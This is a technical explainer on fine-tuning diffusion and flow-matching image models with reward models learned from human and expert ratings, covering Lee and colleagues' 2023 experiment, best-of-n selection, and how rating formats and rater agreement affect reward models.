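# Reward-based fine-tuning of diffusion models from human and expert ratings

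## How diffusion models are trained, and where ratings enter

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers first train it on a large collection of existing data. The resulting base model imitates that data, whether or not people like its outputs. Reward-based fine-tuning then trains the base model further so that its outputs get higher ratings. A rating is any mark, label or choice that a person gives to a generated sample, such as a crowd worker's "good" or "bad" for a picture of two green dogs, or a pathologist's verdict that a generated bone marrow cell is unrealistic.

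### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. Its forward half only destroys. It takes a clean training image $x_0$, which is just a long list of pixel values, and mixes in Gaussian noise over $T$ steps, with $T = 1000$ in their experiments. A fixed schedule $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ sets how much noise enters at each step, and theirs rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. There is no need to run the steps one by one. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_t$, the noisy image at any step is

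$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

By step 1000 the factor in front of $x_0$ has fallen to about 0.006, so $x_T$ is noise for all practical purposes.

The network learns the way back. Its inputs are $x_t$ and $t$, and its output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ is a prediction of the noise in the mixture, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each training step draws an image, a step number and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the squared error of the prediction. The average of that error over all such draws is the denoising loss:

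$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \epsilon} \left[ \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,\; t\right) \right\|^2 \right].$$

To generate an image, the sampler draws $x_T$ from pure noise and then, for $t = T, \dots, 1$, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \left( x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right) + \sigma_t z,$$

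where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise (zero at the last step) and $\sigma_t$ is a fixed size. Large-scale features appear first and details last. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian with an explicit mean and variance, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute, a fact that policy-gradient methods exploit. Sampling is slow, though, because every step needs a pass through the network. Later samplers get by with far fewer than a thousand steps; Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50.

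Up to sign and scale, the predicted noise is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Diffusion researchers call this gradient the "score function", a term unrelated to ratings.

Most useful models also take a condition $c$, which is either a text prompt or a class label such as a cell type. The network becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ and trains on pairs of images and conditions, while the loss keeps its form. For text, an encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network let each region of the image draw on the relevant words. Samplers often strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At every step they compute one noise prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combine them as $(1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$, where a larger weight $w$ makes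 the effect stronger. This works only if training sometimes replaced the prompt with an empty one.

### The denoising loss and the likelihood

The textbook way to fit a generative model is to maximise the log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x_0)$, the log of the probability density that the model assigns to real data. A diffusion model does not yield that number cheaply. Any given image could have arisen along countless denoising paths, and its likelihood is an integral over all of them. Ho and colleagues therefore start from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. The bound splits into one term per step, and nearly every term compares two Gaussians: the distribution of $x_{t-1}$ given both $x_t$ and the clean image, and the distribution that the model uses without seeing the clean image. With fixed variances, that comparison comes down to the squared distance between the two means. In terms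 of noise, the term for step $t$ is, up to a constant,

$$\lambda_t \; \mathbb{E}\, \big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \big\|^2, \qquad \text{where } \lambda_t = \frac{\beta_t^2}{2\, \alpha_t\, (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, \sigma_t^2}.$$

Deleting the weight $\lambda_t$ gives the denoising loss. A low denoising loss on a sample thus roughly means that the sample has a high likelihood. Papers on fine-tuning often write $\log p_\theta$ in formulas where training can only use the denoising loss or the bound.

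Deleting the weight also shifts the emphasis of training toward the noisier steps, where denoising is harder. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule with $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the exact bound weights step 2, where the image is almost clean, about fifty times as heavily as step 500. The simplified loss weights the two steps equally.

To see whether that helped, Ho and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues had introduced in 2017. To compute FID, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through a network already trained to classify photographs, and collects the features from one of its late layers. Each set of features gets a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the distance between real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images is

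$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left( \Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2 (\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2} \right).$$

A lower FID is better. FID measures whole sets of images, so it can't be used to identify individual bad images, and it depends on which real images serve as the reference.

On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, training on the simplified loss instead of the exact bound produced much better images but a slightly worse likelihood bound. FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17 (5.24 when measured against the test images instead of the training images), while the likelihood bound rose from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension, where lower is again better.

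### Latent diffusion, flow matching and LoRA

Training and sampling from a diffusion model directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the most powerful pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and that generating 50,000 samples takes about five days on one GPU. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation by first training an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. At a downsampling factor of 8, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. The diffusion model is then trained on latents with the same denoising loss, and the latent it generates is turned into a picture by a single pass through the decoder. Stable Diffusion, the base model in many of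 the early experiments with ratings, is a latent diffusion model.

Most large image models of 2025 and 2026 use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, attributes the shift to steadier training at scale and fewer sampling steps. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux train this way, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025), and so do video systems such as HunyuanVideo and Wan, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). In the version that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, the path from data to noise is a straight line, $x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the velocity along it, $v = \epsilon - x_0$, again by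 squared error. Generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. Since $\epsilon = x_t + (1 - t)\,v$, a velocity prediction is also a noise prediction, and the two squared errors differ only by the factor $(1 - t)^2$. More generally, Feng (2026) says in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* that the two approaches differ mainly in path and in what the network predicts, and hence in how much weight each noise level gets. Most fine-tuning methods therefore carry over, but the usual flow sampler adds no noise along the way, so methods that raise or lower the probabilities of sampling steps need randomness added to the sampler first.

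Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights also takes a great deal of memory, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way around that. It freezes the base model and adds a small trainable correction to selected layers. Where a layer computed $h = W_0 x$, it now computes

$$h = W_0 x + B A x,$$

where $A$ maps the input down to a few dimensions and $B$ maps it back up. For a 1,024-by-1,024 layer and an inner dimension of 4, training touches 8,192 numbers instead of about a million. Because the whole change sits in $BA$, one can also scale it down to get a model partway between the base and the fine-tuned version, as Clark and colleagues did. Much of the evidence on reward-based fine-tuning comes from LoRA runs. Xu and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers had tested the existing reinforcement learning frameworks for diffusion mostly in that setting, and that full-parameter training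 at scale, with several rewards at once, remained underexplored.

### What likelihood training leaves out

Maximum likelihood training aims for a model whose samples have exactly the distribution of the training data. If one portrait in ten in the training data cuts off the subject's head, one generated portrait in ten should too. Clark and colleagues point out that someone who wants attractive images does not want an exact model of diverse images from the web. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that changing the loss to optimise likelihood more faithfully often makes images worse. One reason is that likelihood also measures accuracy in details that nobody can see. Ho and colleagues estimated that more than half of the information in their model's lossless encoding of an image described imperceptible distortions.

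In specialist fields the problem is nearly the reverse, because the details that matter are visible but only an expert checks them. Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, trained a diffusion model on 2,048 images of bone marrow cells. Some of its outputs looked realistic and scored well on standard measures of fidelity, but a pathologist rejected their nucleus shapes or cell colours as biologically implausible. The loss partly explains this. It sums squared errors over the whole image, so a misshapen nucleus adds no more to the total than an equally large error in the background. With only a few thousand training images, the model may learn the general look of the tissue and miss the rest. FID doesn't help much either, because it contains no clinical knowledge. Sun and colleagues argue that one can't simply write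 a penalty for each fault by hand, because the ways a model can go wrong are too many and too unpredictable to list beforehand.

Clark and colleagues mention two partial remedies that were already common and need no new ratings of the model's outputs, classifier-free guidance and further training on curated images. But guidance strengthens only what the model already associates with the prompt, and a curated set contains good examples but not the model's own mistakes, which ratings of generated samples do show. The gap has also persisted through several generations of better base models. Xu and colleagues, writing about one of the large systems of 2026, still use human ratings because, they say, the pre-training objective does not directly capture composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt.

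### Raising the reward while staying near the base model

Suppose a function $r(x_0, c)$ gives every sample a number that is high when people would rate the sample highly. The goal of fine-tuning is then to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)} \big[\, r(x_0, c) \,\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}} \right).$$

The first term is the average reward of samples that the model itself produces. This is the main difference from ordinary training, which averages over a fixed dataset. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. Black and colleagues' objective has only the first term. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and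 colleagues, 2026) uses both as the general form and sums the penalty over the individual denoising steps, where it is easy to compute.

The ideal solution of this problem has a simple form:

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\, \exp\!\big( r(x_0, c) / \alpha \big).$$

Suppose the base model generates two images equally often, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the first ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. An image that the base model could never generate stays impossible whatever its reward. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-reward image for each prompt. Clark and colleagues saw something similar when they trained hard on a predictor of aesthetic quality. The images improved at first and then became nearly identical. A penalty on distance from the base model can help prevent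 this. Reward-weighted training usually also adds a loss on real or pre-training data (the real-data term) for the same purpose.

In practice $r$ is not available, and asking a person to rate every sample during training would take too long. The usual procedure has three steps. People rate a batch of samples from the base model, a second network called the reward model learns to predict those ratings for new samples, and fine-tuning then uses the reward model's predictions in place of human ratings. The procedure comes from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used it for tasks such as summarising text, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it to make models follow instructions. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the three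 steps to image generation, and Sun and colleagues took their medical version directly from that work.

The first two steps transfer easily, but the third does not, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the probability of each output. A language model gives the exact probability of any text it writes, word by word, whereas the probability of a diffusion model's finished image is not easy to compute. Researchers have dealt with this in four main ways. Reward-weighted training applies the denoising loss to generated samples and multiplies each sample's loss by its reward. Policy-gradient methods treat every denoising step as a decision with a computable probability and make the steps that led to high rewards more likely, using only the value of the reward. Reward backpropagation differentiates the reward with respect to the generated image and passes the gradient back through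 the sampling steps into the diffusion model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of samples in which a person preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model.

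## The three-step method in its first large experiment

Lee and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published their experiment in February 2023. Their base model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, made attractive pictures but often ignored parts of the prompt, especially the number of objects. The researchers therefore aimed to improve alignment (how well the image matches the prompt) while preserving fidelity (how good the image looks).

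### 27,528 images marked good or bad

To get prompts with a clear right answer, Lee and colleagues combined everyday objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds. This produced about 2,700 prompts (2,774 according to the paper's appendix), such as "Two blue dogs in the forest". The base model generated 60 images per prompt in some categories and 6 in others. Two labellers looked at three images from the same prompt at a time and marked each one good or bad, or skipped it if they found it hard to judge. Lee and colleagues thought that two labels were enough for prompts this simple, and that rankings would suit artistic or open-ended prompts better.

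| Prompt type | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |
| All | 27,528 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 5.0% |

The paper describes these labels as class-balanced, so the shares may differ from the base model's raw success rates. However, they agree well with independent results from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). *GenEval* used an object detector to find and count the objects in generated images, and a second network to identify their colours. Stable Diffusion v1.5 got 35% of counting prompts and 76% of colour prompts right, although the counting prompts covered only two to four objects.

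Base models have since become much better at these tasks. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 89% for counting and 88% for colours, and its own best variant at 94% and 95%. *EPIC* (2026) treats GenEval as largely saturated and warns that the old detector fails to recognise some correct images from current models. Anyone repeating the experiment today would need harder prompts.

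### A reward model that also has to recognise the prompt

The reward model builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors, which lie close together when the two match. Lee and colleagues fed both vectors into a small network with two layers of 1,024 units. Its output $r_\phi(x_0, c)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights, lies between 0 and 1. They trained it on the labels, with $y = 1$ for good and $y = 0$ for bad, by squared error:

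$$L_{\text{MSE}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0, c, y)} \left[ \big( y - r_\phi(x_0, c) \big)^2 \right].$$

This loss alone has a weakness. Every image in the data appears only with the prompt that produced it, so a network could fit many labels just by learning which prompts usually fail, without comparing the image with the words. Lee and colleagues added a second loss that makes the comparison necessary and needs no further labelling. If a person has marked an image as good for "red dog", it is almost certainly a bad image of a "green dog". For each good image, a simple rule generates $N - 1$ such wrong prompts, and the reward model must pick out the original from the full set $c_1, \dots, c_N$. It does so through a softmax over its own rewards:

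$$P_\phi(i \mid x_0) = \frac{\exp\big( r_\phi(x_0, c_i)/\tau \big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big( r_\phi(x_0, c_j)/\tau \big)}, \qquad L_{\text{pc}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log P_\phi(i^* \mid x_0) \big].$$

Here $i^*$ is the position of the original prompt, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Lee and colleagues set to 2. They minimised $L_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda L_{\text{pc}}$ with $\lambda = 0.5$. If the picture of the red dog gets a reward of 0.9 with "red dog" and 0.3 with "green dog", and these are the only two prompts in the set, the probability of "red dog" is 0.57. The largest possible gap, 1 against 0, would raise it only to 0.62. The prompt-classification loss therefore never reaches zero, and it keeps pushing the two rewards apart throughout training.

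Lee and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs of new images from the same prompt, checking whether it gave the higher reward to the image people preferred. On prompts with objects absent from the training data, it did so about 80% of the time. It was more accurate than plain CLIP similarity, then a common automatic measure of alignment, and more accurate than the same model without the prompt-classification loss. Halving the number of images per prompt made it less accurate on both familiar and new prompts.

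The choice of wrong prompts probably matters a good deal. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) applied the same softmax to already trained reward models to correct their outputs. One of them, PickScore, is a public reward model trained on people's choices between images. Before this correction, its chance of ranking a good image above a bad one was 0.764. This fell to 0.641 with random prompts in the softmax and rose to 0.780 with near misses written by a language model. Lee and colleagues' published pseudocode draws the number, colour, background and object of each wrong prompt at random, so many of their wrong prompts must have differed from the original in nearly everything and been easy to reject. The reward model might have learned more from closer ones.

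### Fine-tuning on three datasets

With the reward model fixed, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0, c) \sim D_{\text{model}}} \big[ -r_\phi(x_0, c) \log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_0, c) \sim D_{\text{pre}}} \big[ -\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \big].$$

In training, the denoising loss replaces $-\log p_\theta$. The first expectation, the reward-weighted term, is over generated images. An image with a predicted reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second, the real-data term, keeps the outputs close to real pictures. Its weight is the constant $\beta$, which is unrelated to the noise schedule $\beta_t$.

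This loss uses three datasets. About 23,000 of the labelled images went into the reward-weighted term, and the remaining 4,000 or so were used for validation. Lee and colleagues also added 16,000 unlabelled images generated by the base model to the reward-weighted term. These needed no human labels because the reward model computes the weight of every image, labelled or not. The real-data term used 625,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web, after an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality had filtered them.

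Training took 10,000 updates on four A100 GPUs and changed only the denoising network, not the text encoder. Each update used 256 generated and 256 real images, so the model saw each generated image about 65 times and each real one about 4 times. Repeating a small set of generated images this often makes overfitting likely, and the ablation below shows clear signs of it.

### Better alignment, at some cost in fidelity

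The final test used 120 prompts. Half named objects from the training data, and half named bears, wolves, tigers, rabbits or roses, which Lee and colleagues had left out of training. For each prompt, nine raters compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the base model, without knowing which was which. They judged alignment and fidelity separately and could declare a tie.

The fine-tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes on alignment for 50% of the prompts. Among prompts with familiar objects, it gained most on counting, where it was preferred in 69.4% of judgements and the base model in 11.7%. The figures were 58.9% and 10.0% for colours, and 53.3% and 14.4% for backgrounds. The base model had also done worst on counting, so there was more room to improve.

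The human ratings of fidelity are harder to interpret. Counting only prompts with at least seven votes one way, the base model won 15% and the fine-tuned model 10%, which Lee and colleagues describe as a mild loss. But averaging all judgements on familiar objects puts the fine-tuned model slightly ahead, and clearly ahead on colour prompts (53.9% to 28.3%), though with a very wide spread. The human comparison alone would be weak evidence that fine-tuning reduced fidelity.

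FID is more informative. Lee and colleagues measured it with 40,504 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, so it also detects harm to images for prompts unrelated to counting dogs. They trained the model three times, adding one dataset each time, and computed the average reward on the 120 test prompts.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.97 | 0.43 |
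| Fine-tuned on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With unlabelled generated images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With real data added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. The sample images from this run look poor, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding the unlabelled images lowered FID by 5.6 points and raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.79, which suggests that the first run had too few images even for its main task. Adding real data lowered FID by another 4.3 points but did not change the reward. The final model's FID was still 2.8 points worse than the base model's.

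The rewards in this table come from the same reward model that supplied the training weights, so they are not an independent measure of alignment, and the human raters judged only the final version. No run used labelled images and real data without the unlabelled images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the repair real data could have done without them.

### Picking the best samples instead

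A reward model is useful even without fine-tuning. In best-of-$n$ selection, the base model draws $n$ samples for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this the simplest way to improve outputs at generation time. Lee and colleagues tried a variant that keeps the best 4 of 16 images. Compared with four random images from the same model, the selected images won at least seven of nine alignment votes for 46% of the prompts, close to the fine-tuned model's 50%. Selection caused no loss of fidelity.

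The experiment also compared fine-tuning directly with selection. By the same seven-vote margin, the fine-tuned model beat selection on alignment for 20% of the prompts and lost for 10%. On fidelity, it won for 3% and lost for 20%. The biggest difference in alignment was on counting new objects, where fine-tuning won 53.3% of the judgements and selection won 27.2%. Selection was slightly ahead on counting familiar objects. For someone who doesn't mind waiting for sixteen images, selection was arguably the better choice in this experiment.

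The drawback is that the cost comes back with every use. Showing four images means generating sixteen, whereas a fine-tuned model is no slower than its base model. Selection also leaves the model itself unchanged, and it can't return an image that the base model never draws. A standard formula expresses how little it moves the output distribution. Keeping the single best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence from the base model of

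$$\log n - \frac{n - 1}{n},$$

which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares with exact values in several examples. For $n = 16$ the formula gives about 1.8, and for $n = 256$ about 4.5. Each doubling of the sampling cost adds less than 0.7.

More samples help only if the reward model is good enough. Kim and colleagues used several reward models to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 images from Stable Diffusion v2.1. With BLIP-2, a general vision-language model that had not been trained on human ratings of generated images, the selected images got worse as the number of samples grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain an image that a poor reward model overrates.

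Selection and fine-tuning also work together, as Lee and colleagues remarked in a footnote. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) reports that keeping the best of four images improved alignment for two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned. Newer methods save computation by selecting before the images are finished. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a method that compares half-denoised images and continues from the better ones.

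*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a version of it fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, an online policy-gradient method. The fine-tuning had raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in the same style, and a vision-language model picked the best of 16 base-model images for each. Human labellers compared each pick with a single image from the fine-tuned model. In two rounds of labelling, the picks were correct less often than the fine-tuned model's images, by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

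Nearly all of that gap came from the one-fifth of prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On those prompts, selection trailed by 37 and 39 points. On the rest, it was level or slightly ahead. So selection still compares well with much stronger fine-tuning on most of the tasks that Lee and colleagues studied. It does badly where the base model seldom produces a correct image. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the fine-tuned model solved within 128 tries but the base model did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved only half of them.

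Bhatnagar also calculated that best-of-16 took 16.4 times as much computation per prompt as generating one image from the fine-tuned model. At that rate, using the fine-tuned model saves 1,000 GPU-hours after about 134,000 prompts. The Flow-GRPO model took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours to train, so it would need roughly 270,000 prompts to save as much computation as its training used. A popular image service would reach that number quickly, but a research group that needs a few thousand images would not.

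### Faults in the fine-tuned model

Lee and colleagues list several faults that remained after training. For some prompts, the fine-tuned model produced oversaturated images that no longer looked like photographs. It sometimes duplicated objects, and its images for a given prompt were less varied than before. It also still generated the wrong number of objects at times.

The labellers had judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt, so a garish picture of three wolves could be rated "good" just like a natural one. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model had learned from garish pictures with high ratings in the training data. They proposed asking raters to watch for other faults too, such as unnatural colours, impossible anatomy and violations of physics. They also blamed the narrow range of prompts and the small sample of real data. They did not test any of these explanations separately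 in the paper.

The researchers expected online reinforcement learning to do better, because it keeps generating new images from the model and can include a KL penalty against the base model. They left it for later work because it usually needs a lot of tuning and engineering. Three months later, most of them tried it in *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). They saw the same oversaturation in reward-weighted training and thought the fixed dataset was the likely cause. Their raters preferred the online version on both alignment and image quality.

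## Collecting ratings and learning a reward model from them

A reward model can learn only what its ratings contain, which may explain the garish colours in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Developers therefore have to decide before training what to ask raters, who the raters should be and which samples to show them.

### What to ask the raters

Marking each sample good or bad takes the least effort, and it works well when the prompt has a clear right answer. But the marks don't show how good or bad a sample is, so a picture with one dog too many gets the same mark as a picture with no dogs. The marks also depend on how strict each rater is, and once a base model gets most prompts right, nearly every sample is marked good and the marks hardly distinguish between them.

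A rating scale records degrees of quality, and using several scales can separate different kinds of quality. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people rate about 18,000 generated images from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Scales also allow comparisons between images generated from different prompts. But people use scales inconsistently. One rater may give a 4 to an image that another would give a 3, and the same rater may become stricter over a week.

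A choice between two images largely avoids this, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which image is better. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such choices through a web app. The user types a prompt, gets two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. The researchers also piloted a choice among four images and a forced choice between two. Two images with the option of a tie gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

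The drawback is that a choice between two images records only which one the rater preferred. It looks the same whether both images are excellent or both are useless. It also doesn't record the reason, so if the preferred image has better lighting as well as the right number of dogs, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

A full ranking of $k$ images gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine images gives 36. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to sort four to nine images per prompt into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. They got 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, or about 15 per prompt. These pairs are less informative than the same number of separate choices, because misjudging one image out of nine can make eight pairs wrong.

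A checklist records specific faults in an image. Before ranking, the ImageReward annotators also rated each image on seven-point scales and ticked boxes for known problems. The most common problem was distorted bodies, at about 21% of images, followed by repeated objects at about 3%. The answer to a question such as "Does the hand have five fingers?" depends less on taste than the answer to "Is this image good?", but a checklist omits any fault that its author did not think of.

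Some evidence suggests that checklists capture information that pairwise votes miss. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, using a reward model trained on pairwise votes. An AI judge preferred the result to the base model in only 50.7% of comparisons. This rose to 58.9% when they added a second reward, for which a vision-language model checked each image against a list of the content its prompt requested.

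Marking faults on the image itself is the most detailed format and presumably the slowest. Liang and colleagues' annotators clicked on each spot that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image height. They also clicked on the words of the prompt that the image got wrong. Three people annotated each image, and the researchers averaged their marks into a heatmap, so faults that all three noticed stood out. A network trained on these annotations can predict where a new image is faulty, and a generator can then repaint just that region. *ImageDoctor* (2025) similarly uses a model that first locates likely flaws and then reasons about them.

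### Who rates, and how far they agree

Crowd workers are cheap. Trained annotators cost more but can follow detailed instructions. Specialists are needed to rate samples with faults that others would miss, such as a misshapen cell nucleus.

Xu, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators through a professional company. Candidates studied the instructions and took a test, and only those whose answers agreed closely enough with the researchers' were hired. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to other annotators. The instructions also included rules for some conflicts between criteria, such as ranking a less toxic image above a more toxic one that fits the prompt better.

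Even so, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers on 71.2%. Such figures look better than they are, because two people who choose at random between two images agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e = 0.5$, which ignores ties, kappa is about 0.31 for the annotators and 0.42 for the researchers. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. On scales, one can instead look at how far apart the answers lie. Liang and colleagues found that all three raters gave the same number for about 25% of images, and that the highest and lowest ratings were at most one point apart for about 85%.

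Rater disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose that each pair has one image that most people prefer, and that every rater picks it with the same probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so an agreement of 65.3% corresponds to $q \approx 0.78$. Even a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single rater only 78% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would find the favourite in 87% of pairs. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so extra raters help less with the close ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues still saw a gain from combining raters, as the majority view of several annotators matched a researcher's choice in 73.4% of pairs, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator.

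In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair. Annotators first had to get at least 16 of 20 test pairs right, as judged against the choices of 20 professional artists. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in HPDv2, an earlier dataset with ten raters per image. Part of the gain may come from easier pairs, since the new dataset also includes high-quality photographs and a wider range of generators. For training, the team kept only annotated pairs with a confidence above 95%, which gives clean labels but few examples of close calls.

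Ratings can also come from the people who write the prompts. Pick-a-Pic's raters were volunteers who wanted pictures for themselves and knew what they had in mind. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict these users' choices, and they scored 68.0%. Random guessing scores 56.8%, because the measure gives half a point when either the prediction or the true answer is a tie. PickScore, the reward model trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, but the people making the predictions had no access to what the users wanted.

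Some disagreement between raters reflects differences in taste, which training cannot remove. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together learns an average that may not suit any individual. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can also study individual users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a personal reward for each of the 631 users with the most choices and tests it on 50 held-out pairs from that user.

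Careless or tired raters often answer too fast. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged at an unreasonable pace or ran several copies of the app at once, and they initially limited each user to 1,000 interactions. A gradual change in a rater's standards is harder to notice, so the usual check is to show a few earlier samples again and compare the answers. If a rater's agreement with their own earlier answers falls over time, the cause is fatigue or drift, not a difference between people. Drift does the most damage to ratings on a scale, because a rater who has become stricter across the board gives lower numbers but still makes the same choices between two images.

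### Which samples to show

Ratings are most useful on samples that resemble what the model will produce during fine-tuning. Reward models trained on older images do worse on newer ones. HPSv2, trained on HPDv2, predicts 83.3% of the choices in that dataset's test set but only 65.3% in the test set of HPDv3, a 2025 dataset by Ma and colleagues. PickScore, which was trained on neither dataset, falls from 79.8% to 65.6%. Ma and colleagues' own reward model also scores 8.5 points lower on the HPDv3 test set than on the HPDv2 one, so the newer test set is also harder in itself.

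The prompts also need variety. Xu, Liu and colleagues started from 1.8 million prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. To select 10,000 of them, they turned each prompt into a vector and used an algorithm that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. Without this step, raters would spend much of their time on near-copies of popular requests. Kirstain and colleagues argue for using real users' prompts rather than captions of everyday photographs, because people mostly want pictures of things that can't be photographed.

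Known failures deserve extra attention, and fine-tuning can create new ones. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a fine-tuned model and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic images when the prompt asked for another style. Ratings of the base model's outputs would probably contain few examples of either. They wrote automatic detectors for both faults, but a team with raters could instead have collected new ratings of the fine-tuned model's outputs.

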